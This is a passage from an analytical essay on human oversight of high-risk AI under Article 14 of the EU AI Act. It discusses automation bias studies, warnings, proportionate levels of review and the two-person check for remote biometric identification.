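- **Transparency.** The public can learn how oversight works, how well overseers perform and whether they use AI themselves.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on after two years has less time to learn how a complicated system fails, and a group can amplify its members' mistakes. Laux also warns that evidence of effectiveness is easier to define for safety than for fairness, because people agree that deaths are bad but disagree about what counts as a fair ranking.

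Laux thought it would be "too much" to read a duty to test oversight empirically into the Commission's proposal. In later work, he and Ruschemeier take the stricter view that providers must assess their oversight measures, although this assessment need not be an experiment. Laux is less sceptical of oversight than Green. He writes that the essence of oversight is keeping technology under human control, and that his principles are not an argument for removing people.

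### Recent doubts about Article 14

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) applies some of these objections to the AI Act itself. It compares the phrase "human in the loop" with greenwashing, because companies can use it to reassure the public without showing what the person contributes. It also says the meaning of effective oversight under Article 14 is "not yet clear in legal terms". The paper cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly in making decisions. The losses were clearest where the AI was better than the person, while combining the two improved performance where it was not. These averages do not show that oversight fails for every high-risk system, but they cast doubt on the claim that adding a reviewer must help.

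*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the Act, warns that oversight may remain an "illusion of control" unless its conditions are made explicit. The paper still treats oversight as necessary. It recommends a systematic account of what people cannot do and stress tests that examine overseers' incentives.

Another objection is that overseers may get worse at the job by doing it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent by practising tasks that AI now does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little direction. Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and they may never develop the skills to notice a mistake. The paper says that governance frameworks, including the AI Act, list what overseers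 must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

Some of their evidence comes from people who use chatbots or coding tools for their own work, which differs from assigned oversight of a benefits system, but the mechanism could apply there too. A council's experienced caseworkers learned to assess claims by hand, while those who join after the tool arrives may only ever confirm its recommendations. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the "necessary competence". The council could preserve this by having everyone decide some claims each month without the tool, though that would use up part of the time the tool was meant to save. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar protections, including rotating staff and training them to recognise fatigue.

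### Oversight as one safeguard among several

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that human oversight does not have to be the only safeguard. Under Article 14(2), oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the other requirements, so the provider must already have dealt with data quality, accuracy and design. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as one layer in a larger risk management architecture, because it cannot address every risk.

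The Act also closes much of the loophole that concerns Green. Genuine human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But in the Commission's view it does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so a council cannot avoid the Act's other requirements just by involving a caseworker.

This reply is strong against the claim that legislators relied on oversight alone, but weaker against the worry about false security, because the provider may rely on oversight when it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the benefits firm expects caseworkers to catch 40 of 50 errors and so counts ten as the remaining risk. If they catch only five, 45 families receive a wrong decision. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not specify how far the provider may count on human checks to reduce it. A firm could answer Green by showing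 that the risk would be acceptable even if caseworkers caught nothing, but few firms with a high-risk product may be able to show this.

### Dignity and accountability

Oversight may be worth having even if it does not make decisions more accurate. Laux lists legitimacy, accountability, dignity and human autonomy among the reasons scholars and policymakers give for it. A family that loses its housing benefit may want to explain its circumstances to someone who can understand them and change the decision, and may want a person to answer for the outcome. Fink stresses the limits of people's ability to check accuracy but also sees value in listening to those affected.

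Article 14(2) allows for these reasons because it protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights begins with human dignity. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to put human autonomy first, even if this leads to occasional human error. They add that the people subject to the decision may bear the consequences of those errors.

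Courts show why accuracy cannot be the only standard. Laux and Ruschemeier note that no test outside legal procedure can establish that a judgment is correct. *Judges-in-the-loop* examines how judges who use decision-support systems may also become responsible for overseeing them. If a judge departs from a system's suggestion, nobody can simply count the departure as an error or a correction, but the parties can still ask whether the judge considered their arguments and gave reasons.

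This defence has limits. At the waterworks, customers need safe water, and a person who watches the chlorine dose without improving it does nothing for their dignity. In the benefits office, a caseworker who confirms a refusal in 45 seconds has not listened to the family, and one who cannot change the result cannot properly answer for it. Oversight meant to serve dignity and accountability therefore needs time and authority too. Someone assessing it would have to check whether families got a hearing and reasons from a person able to change the outcome, because an error rate does not show this.

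## Does awareness of automation bias prevent it?

An overseer who accepts whatever the system proposes does not reduce risk. Only Article 14(4)(b) names this problem, automation bias, and its remedy is to make overseers aware of it. The clause makes sense only if knowing about automation bias helps people resist it. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption on radiologists, orthopaedic clinicians, recruiters, bank staff and members of the public.

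### What the clause requires

The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of a "possible tendency" to over-rely on the system. A caseworker may know that the benefits tool makes mistakes and that people tend to trust such tools too much. Noticing that they are trusting it too much on the claim in front of them is harder. "Possible tendency" seems to require only general knowledge of the bias, but "remain" suggests that this knowledge has to last while the system is in use, so a single slide in an introductory course would be a weak way to comply.

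Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias, and they explain why naming one is awkward. Legislators often borrow technical terms, but they can give them a legal meaning, as the Act does with "AI system". Automation bias is a finding of behavioural psychology, and the short definition in Article 14(4)(b) simplifies decades of research. To apply the clause properly, a provider has to consider current research, which is still uncertain about what causes the bias. As far as they know, EU law had also never obliged anyone to make a person aware of a bias, so providers have no older duty to guide them.

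### Who controls the causes

Article 14(4)(b) binds only the provider, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of responsibility does not match the causes that psychologists have identified. The table uses their list of causes, and its last column is an interpretation of the Act's wording.

| Cause | Who mainly controls it | Rule that could cover it |
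|---|---|---|
| Interface design and the way it presents information | Provider | Article 14(1) and 14(4)(b) |
| Information about the bias in the instructions | Provider | Articles 13 and 14(4)(b) |
| Training | Deployer, often with the provider's material | Article 26(2), "training" |
| Workload and working environment | Deployer | Article 26(2), "support" |
| Complexity of the task | Both | Articles 14(3) and 26(2), indirectly |
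| Tiredness and conscientiousness | Deployer, through shifts and selection | Article 26(2), indirectly |
| Accountability for results | Deployer | No express rule |
| Social environment | Deployer | No express rule |

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a 2021 article on medical AI, reports that a high workload, a complex task, time pressure and confidence in the system all make automation bias more likely. It concludes that various measures can reduce the bias but none can reliably remove it. A deployer that sets poor working conditions, such as a council that gives each caseworker 120 files a day, could therefore lose much of the benefit of a well-designed screen.

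The article also distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A caseworker might wrongly stop a payment because the tool recommended it, or overlook a family's hardship because the tool did not flag it. A warning beside each recommendation would do little to prevent the second kind of error.

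Automation bias also plays no role in whether the Act classifies a system as high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the filter in Article 6(3) can exempt a tool that is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. People may still rely too much on a tool that is only meant to support them, but if the provider correctly applies the filter, Article 14(4)(b) does not apply to that tool.

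### How often people follow wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast findings. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

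According to the review, the experiment has strong internal validity, but its figures should not be applied directly to practice. They measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, at an error rate the researchers chose, so they do not show how often a real product misleads its users.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, tested a working AI system that detects anterior cruciate ligament ruptures on knee MRI scans. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals diagnosed the same 200 scans twice, 14 days apart, once with the AI and once without it. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would start with the AI. The clinicians' accuracy was 87.2 per cent without the AI and 96.4 per cent with it.

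The clinicians made 8,000 diagnoses with the AI's help. In 833 cases, a correct AI diagnosis led a clinician who had been wrong alone to the right answer. In 132 cases, a wrong AI diagnosis misled a clinician who had been right alone. The study defines this as automation bias. These cases made up 45.5 per cent of the 290 mistakes that clinicians made with the AI.

Bauer goes too far in citing the 45.5 per cent as a case of Article 14(4)(b) failing in a way that the provision anticipates but cannot prevent. On the study's figures, the clinicians alone made about 1,020 mistakes and the AI alone would have made about 730, but together they made 290, far fewer than either. All the clinicians also received the same guidance about the AI's reliability, so the study cannot show whether people who know about the bias do better than people who do not.

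The study's figures also qualify the sceptics' claim that people cannot tell good advice from bad. In about 7 per cent of the 8,000 cases, the clinician made the correct diagnosis alone and the AI then gave wrong advice. The clinicians kept their correct diagnosis in about three-quarters of these cases.

Teams of humans and AI usually do worse than this, according to a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a live ultrasound test that found no benefit from the AI. Twenty operators scanned the same five patients, and their biopsy recommendations were 69.8 per cent accurate before they saw the AI's advice and 69.2 per cent accurate afterwards. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent between operators because the way they held and aimed the probe affected the image it received. Five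 patients are too few for a general conclusion, but the test shows that overseers can contribute to the errors they are supposed to catch.

Unlike most Annex III decisions, medical scans often have a right answer that researchers can establish, for example from later surgery. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied work closer to the hiring and credit examples in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the Commission's JRC. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a fair or a biased AI, then explored the results in interviews and workshops.

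The professionals were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, according to the JRC's EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. The EU Policy Lab concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The result suggests that the quality of the recommendations mattered more than the professionals' ability to filter them, which supports the Act's requirement that providers reduce risks through design first.

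### What a warning changes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on warnings. In three experiments, participants imagined they were clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis, so people could do the task well without help. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same near-even mix of colours. The participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

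In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI's accuracy. Those told that 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 per cent of the samples on which it gave bad advice. The error rate was 20 per cent among those told that 80 per cent were correct, and 29 per cent among those given no figure. Only the difference between the "20 per cent wrong" group and the group given no figure was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

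The second experiment tested a general warning that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. Among 198 participants, those who read the warning misclassified about 17 per cent of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with about 30 per cent for those who did not. The third experiment repeated this test with 243 people and added a group that worked without the AI. Vicente and Matute found no clear difference between the warned and unwarned groups while the AI was on, and both groups made many more errors than the one without it.

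The warning may have had a delayed benefit in the third experiment. Once the AI was off, the unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while the warned participants did not. If a council has its staff decide some claims without the tool to keep up their skills, they may carry the tool's mistakes into that work.

Knowing that an AI makes mistakes did not prevent people from following its mistakes. In the first experiment, the students who received no accuracy figure gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate (22.3 per cent, when the true rate was 16.7 per cent), yet they made the most errors. In the second, 82 per cent of the unwarned participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's results.

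However, these experiments do not quite test Article 14(4)(b), because they warned participants that AI can be wrong, while the clause concerns people's tendency to rely on it too much. A message such as "most people in your position accept wrong recommendations more often than they think" might work better or worse, but neither these experiments nor the knee study compared people who did and did not receive such a message.

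### Training, confidence scores and explanations

Before the test in the knee study, the researchers explained the AI system's performance to the clinicians, showed them correct and incorrect AI diagnoses, and told them not to rely on the system completely, particularly when its confidence was low. The screen also showed the AI's confidence level and a corresponding colour. The AI still misled clinicians most often when its confidence was only 25 per cent. The study had no untrained group, so it cannot show how many more mistakes the clinicians would have made without this help.

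The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. They knew it made errors but thought these were obvious. The case for awareness is weakest here, because people may accept that automation bias exists and still believe it does not affect them. Instead of a general notice, a provider could show overseers their own record, such as how often they accepted a planted error.

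Expertise seems to reduce automation bias more reliably than notices do, but it does not eliminate it. In the knee study, the AI misled each specialist 1.6 times on average, each trainee 3.1 times and each clinician without specialist training 4.5 times. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists also resisted wrong advice better than the others. This supports the competence requirement that Article 26(2) places on deployers. However, the least specialised clinicians gained the most from the AI. Their accuracy rose from 79.0 to 95.5 per cent, so a hospital that allowed only specialists to use the system would lose much of its benefit.

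Explanations have a mixed record, as the experiment on antidepressant choices showed. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to the performance of people and AI together. A provider therefore cannot assume that adding an explanation to a credit score makes loan officers more critical of it, and has to test whether the explanation helps them spot wrong scores.

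### Making people judge for themselves

Awareness measures rely on people to resist a suggestion they can see. Another approach changes when, or whether, they see it. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues made some participants either decide before seeing the AI's answer or wait for it. These participants relied on wrong answers less than people who received explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. Customer pressure may therefore lead providers to drop the most effective ones.

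Wang and colleagues explored a more selective method, which they call suppression. They used their results to estimate the range of AI outputs that would mislead clinicians more often than correct them, which covered 16 of the 200 scans. They calculated what would have happened if the system had hidden its diagnosis for those 16 scans and clinicians had made the same decisions they made without AI.

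| Outcome with the AI's help | All diagnoses shown | 16 diagnoses hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician misled by the AI | 132 | 77 |
| Clinician corrected by the AI | 833 | 806 |
| Mistakes in total | 290 | 265 |

Total mistakes fell by an estimated 8.6 per cent, a modest gain with little downside. The figure is an estimate because the researchers did not repeat the test with the diagnoses hidden. They also calculated the range from the same data on which they measured the benefit, which tends to make a method look better than it is. Two of them worked for an AI company, and several held a patent on the model. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, applied the idea to predictions that are less accurate for certain groups of patients. They concluded that it can improve joint performance,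 which gives the idea some independent support.

The hiring tool already does something similar when it leaves an unreadable CV unscored. It could also hide the scores of applicants it cannot assess reliably, so that recruiters would read those applications in full. This works only if the chain gives recruiters the time, so even a measure the provider builds depends on the deployer's staffing.

Laux and Ruschemeier also look at simpler forms of friction proposed for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts, including on-screen reminders, a slower pace, simplified tasks and a record of past decisions. They caution that these measures may not transfer directly to automation bias, which is mainly a problem of attention and differs from social prejudice.

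Most of these methods do not make anyone more aware of automation bias. Hiding an unreliable score, for example, reduces over-reliance even if the recruiter has never heard of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for unnecessarily limiting its measures against the bias to awareness. Providers can still use other measures under the general duty in Article 14(1), but Article 14(4)(b) does not expressly require them.

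### Too little trust

An overseer can also reject good advice, and Article 14 does not name this error. Article 14(4)(c), which requires overseers to be able to interpret the output correctly, covers it at most indirectly.

Indiscriminate distrust of AI can cause more mistakes than it prevents. In the knee study, clinicians who had been wrong alone accepted a correct AI diagnosis about 97 per cent of the time. Suppose a warning had made clinicians half as likely to change their minds in either direction. They would have avoided being misled in 66 of 132 cases but lost about 416 of the 833 corrections, a net increase of roughly 350 mistakes. A warning is useful only if it makes people more sceptical of wrong outputs than of right ones.

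How often AI advice corrects overseers rather than misleads them depends on the quality of the AI and the skill of the overseer. The AI corrected specialists 40 times and misled them 14 times, a ratio of about three to one. For clinicians without specialist training, the ratio was eight to one. The same warning about automation bias could therefore help specialists but harm clinicians without that training.

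All three groups in Vicente and Matute's first experiment did equally well on the samples where the AI was right, so the warnings did not make people reject correct advice. But those samples were easy to classify without help, so the result is weak evidence about loan applications, where an officer may not know the right answer. Vicente and Matute also note earlier findings that people who see an AI fail at the start follow it less and can become too reluctant to use it.

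The JRC study points to a different problem. An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. This fits with the later finding that they followed fair and biased systems equally, since people who pay little attention to advice will not distinguish good from bad. If they ignored the advice, a warning about over-reliance addresses the wrong error. The recruiters may need a reason to take a fair recommendation seriously, particularly when it contradicts their own prejudice.

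### What the results mean for the two readings

On the simplest reading of Article 14(4)(b) as a duty to provide means, the benefits firm complies once it has told caseworkers about automation bias. The experiments are compatible with this reading, because the clause requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware, but they weaken the claim that a notice is adequate protection. Even the best-informed students in the first warning experiment misclassified 13 per cent of the samples on which the AI was wrong, against about 5 to 7 per cent of equally difficult samples on which it was right.

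The more demanding means reading requires that a competent overseer be able to notice and correct errors in normal conditions. Whether a system appears to meet this standard depends on how the provider measures that ability. The participants in the warning experiments could easily classify the samples on their own, so a test without the AI would have shown that they were able to catch its mistakes, but many did not catch them when the AI was on the screen. A provider therefore learns little from testing overseers without the system running.

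This supports the results reading, but a strict version of it has a problem, because the bias persisted among trained specialists who had warnings and confidence scores. If the bias occurs under good conditions as well as bad ones, its occurrence alone doesn't show whether a provider was careless. A fairer test would compare the provider's design with another feasible design, measuring how often overseers follow wrong outputs and reject correct ones under each.

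### A study that could decide between them

An experiment could establish whether awareness of automation bias is enough to protect people in practice, which is the factual question behind the dispute, though it could not settle what "enabled" means in Article 14. It would need to follow real overseers using a real tool for several months, because a short test cannot show whether they "remain" aware.

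Several councils could, for instance, assign their caseworkers to groups at random. One group would receive only a notice about automation bias. Another would receive the notice and a screen that asks for their own decision before it shows the recommendation. Half of each group would have a normal caseload and half a lighter one, to separate the effect of the provider's design from that of the deployer's staffing. A further group would work without the tool. The researchers would also ask caseworkers how often they thought the tool had misled them, to compare awareness with behaviour.

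*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. But asking for an initial decision is itself a remedy for automation bias, so the study could not do this in the group that receives only the notice. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* by having nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without a real AI product, at least four weeks apart. Caseworkers could do the same with old claims whose correct outcome auditors had already established.

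The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose caseworkers given only a notice follow 30 per cent of wrong recommendations, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 20 per cent. They would need about 290 wrong recommendations in each group. If the tool is wrong in 5 per cent of claims, each group would need about 5,800 claims, and more in practice because decisions by the same caseworker tend to be similar. Using old claims with known errors would considerably reduce the number of claims needed.

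If the notice alone brought errors close to the level of caseworkers without the tool, at a normal caseload and after several months, the means reading would protect people adequately. If caseworkers knew about the bias but made fewer errors only with the redesigned screen, a provider that stopped at a notice would have left out a protection it could have built, which is the main point of the results reading. If the lighter caseload had a large effect, Article 26(2) would be the more important safeguard, and it would be unfair to judge the provider by results that the council's staffing had caused.

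## How much oversight is proportionate?

Lighter caseloads may help caseworkers catch more errors, but Article 14 does not require a council to check everything as carefully as it can. Three open-ended phrases determine how much oversight is enough, and each answers a different question:

- Under Article 14(3), measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This phrase governs how strong they have to be.
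- Under Article 14(3)(a), the provider builds measures into the system "when technically feasible". This phrase governs which measures belong in the product and which the provider may leave to its customer.
- Under Article 14(4), overseers must have the five listed abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". The dispute here is whether a provider may omit one of the abilities altogether.

Low risk directly affects only how elaborate a product's stop procedure has to be. A provider that confuses this with whether a procedure is needed at all might wrongly leave it out. The EDPS (2025) warns that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave the duties of providers and deployers unclear, which weakens protection for the people affected.

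### How strong the measures must be

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. Suppose one benefits tool wrongly delays one letter in 20, and another wrongly ends payments to one family in 1,000. The second tool makes errors fifty times less often, but it probably needs stricter oversight because a family that loses its payments may lose its home.

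A provider cannot argue that its system acts too independently for people to supervise it closely, because the provider chose that level of autonomy and could lower it. AESIA adds that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding its testing and governance must be.

The same software can need different amounts of oversight in different contexts. A faulty ranking matters little if a recruiter will interview all twelve applicants for a post. But if 600 people apply for twelve interview slots, the ranking largely determines who gets an interview.

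Krzysztof Wojdyło, in his commentary for In Principle, interprets "proportionate" as referring to how intensive oversight should be. People might check a system that poses small risks only at set intervals, while a highly autonomous system with serious effects could need constant real-time monitoring.

### What the provider has to build in

Whether a measure is technically feasible depends on the standard of comparison. Article 8 of the Act requires high-risk systems to comply "taking into account" their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider should therefore judge feasibility by what competent developers can do rather than by what its own staff know. It does not have to use a technique that has worked only in a laboratory.

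It also matters whether feasibility is judged before or after a system is designed. A firm might choose a design that cannot pause between scoring an application and sending the decision, then claim that a pause is not feasible. Wojdyło argues that providers should adapt a system's architecture to Article 14, and that relaxing the article to suit the architecture would leave oversight without real significance. He accepts that this will slow some systems built to handle huge numbers of cases quickly.

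Feasible features are not always necessary. For example, a provider could add detailed explanations to almost any system, but an operator who only needs to know that a sensor has failed may be better off without them.

If a measure cannot be built into the software, the provider can assign it to the deployer, but only if it is "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". An instruction to recalculate every result by hand would fail that test in a busy office. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) can help providers find alternatives. It interprets each oversight ability in the Commission's proposal at a technical, a socio-technical and a governance level, so that software, working practices and organisational rules can all contribute. If none of these can control a serious risk, the provider has to narrow the system's purpose or reduce its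 autonomy.

### Whether a provider may leave an ability out

Under the narrow reading of "as appropriate and proportionate", every high-risk system must give overseers all five abilities and only the form of each may vary, while the wide reading allows a provider to omit an ability that does not suit its system.

Wojdyło takes a position between them. He thinks legislators used both adjectives deliberately, with "appropriate" meaning that the measures should fit the nature of the system. On this reading, a provider might not have to let people decide against using a system whose effects are easy to undo. But he warns against using "appropriate" to excuse not applying the measures in Article 14. In his view, people must always have real oversight and be able to halt the system and prevent or reverse its undesirable effects.

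He also reads point (d) as offering alternatives. If every system had to let people reverse its output, the Act would in effect ban systems with irreversible outputs, including some medical devices and systems in critical infrastructure. A provider can instead let the overseer decide against using the system before the effect occurs.

The English wording fits both readings, because "enabled, as appropriate" can mean enabled in a suitable way or enabled only where suitable. Supporters of the narrow reading can argue that the list is already flexible, so a provider rarely needs to drop an ability. Point (e), for example, accepts "a similar procedure" in place of a button. Opponents can reply that if the list is already flexible, the opening words must add something more, such as permission to omit an ability. But those words could instead add flexibility about detail and intensity.

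Recital 73 gives each side some support. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, it provides that measures should guarantee "where appropriate" that the system responds to its human operator, and Wojdyło infers that legislators did not want to force this on every provider. But the recital also calls it "essential, as appropriate" to include mechanisms that help a person decide whether to intervene or stop the system. Something essential can hardly be optional, so "as appropriate" more naturally describes the form these mechanisms take. Article 14(4) also uses "as appropriate", which gives some reason to read it the same way. The evidence is modest, since the drafters may have used "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" interchangeably.

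The state-of-the-art rule in Article 8 slightly favours the narrow reading. It affects how a provider complies, but the same sentence first requires the provider to meet all the requirements. The rule can excuse a provider from explaining a model better than current techniques allow, but that excuse weakens as techniques improve.

Proportionality is also a general principle of EU law. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice held that a measure must be appropriate and necessary for its aim. Where several suitable measures exist, the authorities must choose the least onerous, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. The principle limits legislators and authorities, so it would apply to a regulator that ordered a provider to add a stop function. The regulator could not insist on a stop button if a written procedure would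 protect people equally well, or on any stop function if no way of stopping the system would reduce any risk.

Other language versions, which have the same authority as the English one, could help decide between the wide and narrow readings. A text requiring the abilities "to the extent" appropriate would favour the wide reading, since the extent might be nil, while one requiring them "in an appropriate manner" would favour the narrow reading. Neither wording would be decisive alone. The English, French (European Union, 2024) and German versions all define risk, the concept behind the weighing, by the probability and severity of harm.

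Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, which suggests a fairly strict rule: a provider may omit an ability only if no form of it would help reduce a risk. The provider would have to explain any omission in its technical documentation, where the Act already requires an assessment of the oversight measures needed.

### Every decision, a sample or only the totals

A deployer can have people review every decision, review a sample, or monitor only aggregate results such as error rates and differences between groups. It also has to choose whether they do this before or after the decisions take effect. Wojdyło finds no general duty in the Act for a person to take part in every decision, except in remote biometric identification and in assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. In these two cases, low risk or high volume cannot justify leaving the person out. Article 5(1)(d) bans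 crime risk assessments based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it allows systems that support a human assessment.

Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to look for fraud among 100,000 recipients. The system flags 2,000 people a year, 200 of them wrongly, and a proper review takes half an hour.

| Level of review | Staff time per year | Wrong flags that people could find |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 1,000 hours | Up to 200 |
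| A random sample of 5 per cent | 50 hours | About 10 |
| Aggregate results only | A few hours | None individually, though a pattern may be visible |

If a flag suspends a person's payments at once, reviewing only a sample of flags leaves about 190 innocent people without their payments. Reviewing every flag before suspension takes less than one full-time post, so the agency would struggle to argue that it is disproportionate. AESIA reaches a similar conclusion for its hypothetical welfare system, because the decisions have a serious impact and do not need to be immediate.

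If a flag only triggers a letter asking for documents, and payments continue, reviewing a sample of flags might be enough. The letter can still cause distress, and some people will not answer it, so a caseworker should look at the file before stopping anyone's payments.

The agency also has a reason to review a small random sample of the 98,000 people whom the system did not flag. Reviewing all of them would take 49,000 hours. A sample would show whether the system overlooks the same irregularities in one group that it flags in another, which the flagged files alone cannot show.

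An employer can usually correct a wrong salary decision with back pay. Wojdyło uses an AI system that decides pay rises as an example of the most distant kind of supervision, in which people check only that the results stay within a defined level of parity.

A check of overall figures can miss unfairness. Suppose men and women both receive an average pay rise of 3 per cent, but half of the women work part-time and receive 2 per cent while the other women receive 4 per cent. The part-time workers have lost out, and the overall averages would not show it. Nor would they show that the system gave one employee no rise because it treated her parental leave as poor attendance.

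On the other hand, a manager who reads one file at a time would probably miss a small but consistent gap between two departments. A proportionate arrangement could therefore combine aggregate checks with a review of every pay rise that an employee contests. It should also include a random sample, since employees who do not know how the system treated them are unlikely to complain. The provider would have to let staff open and change any individual result, even if they rarely do so, because point (d) requires that they be able to override the system "in any particular situation".

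Some systems act too quickly for anyone to check a decision in advance. For example, an AI safety component in an electricity network might detect a fault and disconnect the line within a tenth of a second, before an engineer could notice the alarm. If the component had to wait for approval, the fault could injure someone or start a fire, so prior review would increase the risk that oversight is supposed to reduce.

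This example challenges Wojdyło's rule that people must be able to examine each case before an irreversible effect occurs. He acknowledges that this may be very difficult in critical infrastructure. One solution is to have people decide earlier. Engineers could choose the lines on which the component may operate, set the conditions in which it may act, and exclude a line that supplies a hospital without backup power. They could also switch to a conventional protection device at any time, reconnect a line after a false alarm, and review every disconnection afterwards, perhaps 30 a year.

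On the narrow reading, this arrangement can satisfy point (d) if deciding in advance where to use the component counts as deciding "in any particular situation". On the wide reading, the provider could say that overriding an individual disconnection is not appropriate for this product. Both readings lead to much the same design, but the narrow one requires the provider to look for another point at which people can intervene.

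AESIA lets the deployer choose the level of review and expects the provider to supply the technical means for it. This works only if the product supports more than one level. If a fraud system shows users only monthly totals, the deployer cannot choose a more detailed level of review.

### Whose risks count, and whether costs do

The risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in Article 14(2) can affect people other than the subject of a decision, such as a repair crew working near a power line or patients who depend on its electricity. An agency's losses from undetected fraud are not among the risks that human oversight has to address, though they may be a good reason to use a fraud system.

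Harm caused by oversight itself also counts. If the agency spent three weeks reviewing each new benefit claim before paying it, eligible families would go without money for those weeks. It could protect them better by paying approved claims at once and reviewing only proposed refusals before they take effect.

Article 14(3) does not list the provider's costs as a factor, and its phrase "technically feasible" does not mean affordable. Article 8(2) aims to minimise burdens, but only by letting makers of certain regulated products combine their testing, reporting and documentation with existing procedures. Recital 73 mentions unnecessary burden only in connection with two-person verification.

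A provider can still argue that cost should count. Article 1, as reproduced in VdA's *Are you Ready for the AI Act?*, includes support for innovation among the Act's purposes, alongside a high level of protection. Article 14(4) does not limit "proportionate" to a list of factors that leaves out cost, and the Council added the word to avoid excessive requirements. The general principle of proportionality also favours the cheaper of two equally protective measures.

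Suppose a credit scoring firm could spend €20,000 on a queue that holds refusals for review or €400,000 on redesigning its whole system. If both options let loan officers correct the same wrong refusals in time, the firm may choose the queue. If the queue would let through 50 more wrong refusals a year, the saving alone would not justify choosing it. The hardest case is an expensive measure that prevents very little harm. A provider could argue that the burden is disproportionate to the benefit, but Article 14 does not indicate at what point that becomes true.

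The deployer's budget matters in practice. If a provider's safeguard requires ten extra loan officers at every bank, and the provider knows the banks will not hire them, the safeguard will not work. The provider then has to find a measure the banks can realistically carry out, or build more of the protection into its product.

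## Does a second reviewer make biometric identification safer?

For most high-risk systems, the provider decides which oversight measures are proportionate, but for remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people have checked it. The protection this gives depends on how independently the two people work and on how many searches the rule still covers after its exception for police, border and asylum authorities.

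### Which searches the rule covers

Article 14(5) applies to the remote biometric identification systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission sets three conditions for these systems: their purpose is to establish who someone is, they do this without the person's active involvement, and they compare the person's biometric data (such as a face, fingerprint, voice or way of walking) with a reference database. For example, a football club's security staff would be using such a system if they took a face from CCTV footage of a fight between fans in the stadium and searched for it in a database of banned supporters.

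A passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph only confirms that they are who they claim to be. The Act calls this verification and excludes it from point 1(a) because it is likely to have a minor impact on people's rights. Remote systems, however, typically observe many people at once, according to *Recital 17* on the European Commission's site.

The number of comparisons is another reason to treat the two differently. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. A passport gate makes one comparison per traveller, so it rarely makes this mistake. A search through a database of a million people makes a million comparisons, so it would return about ten wrong faces even if the person being searched for was not in it. If the passport gate also compares the traveller's face with a criminal database, the Commission's draft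 treats that as remote biometric identification.

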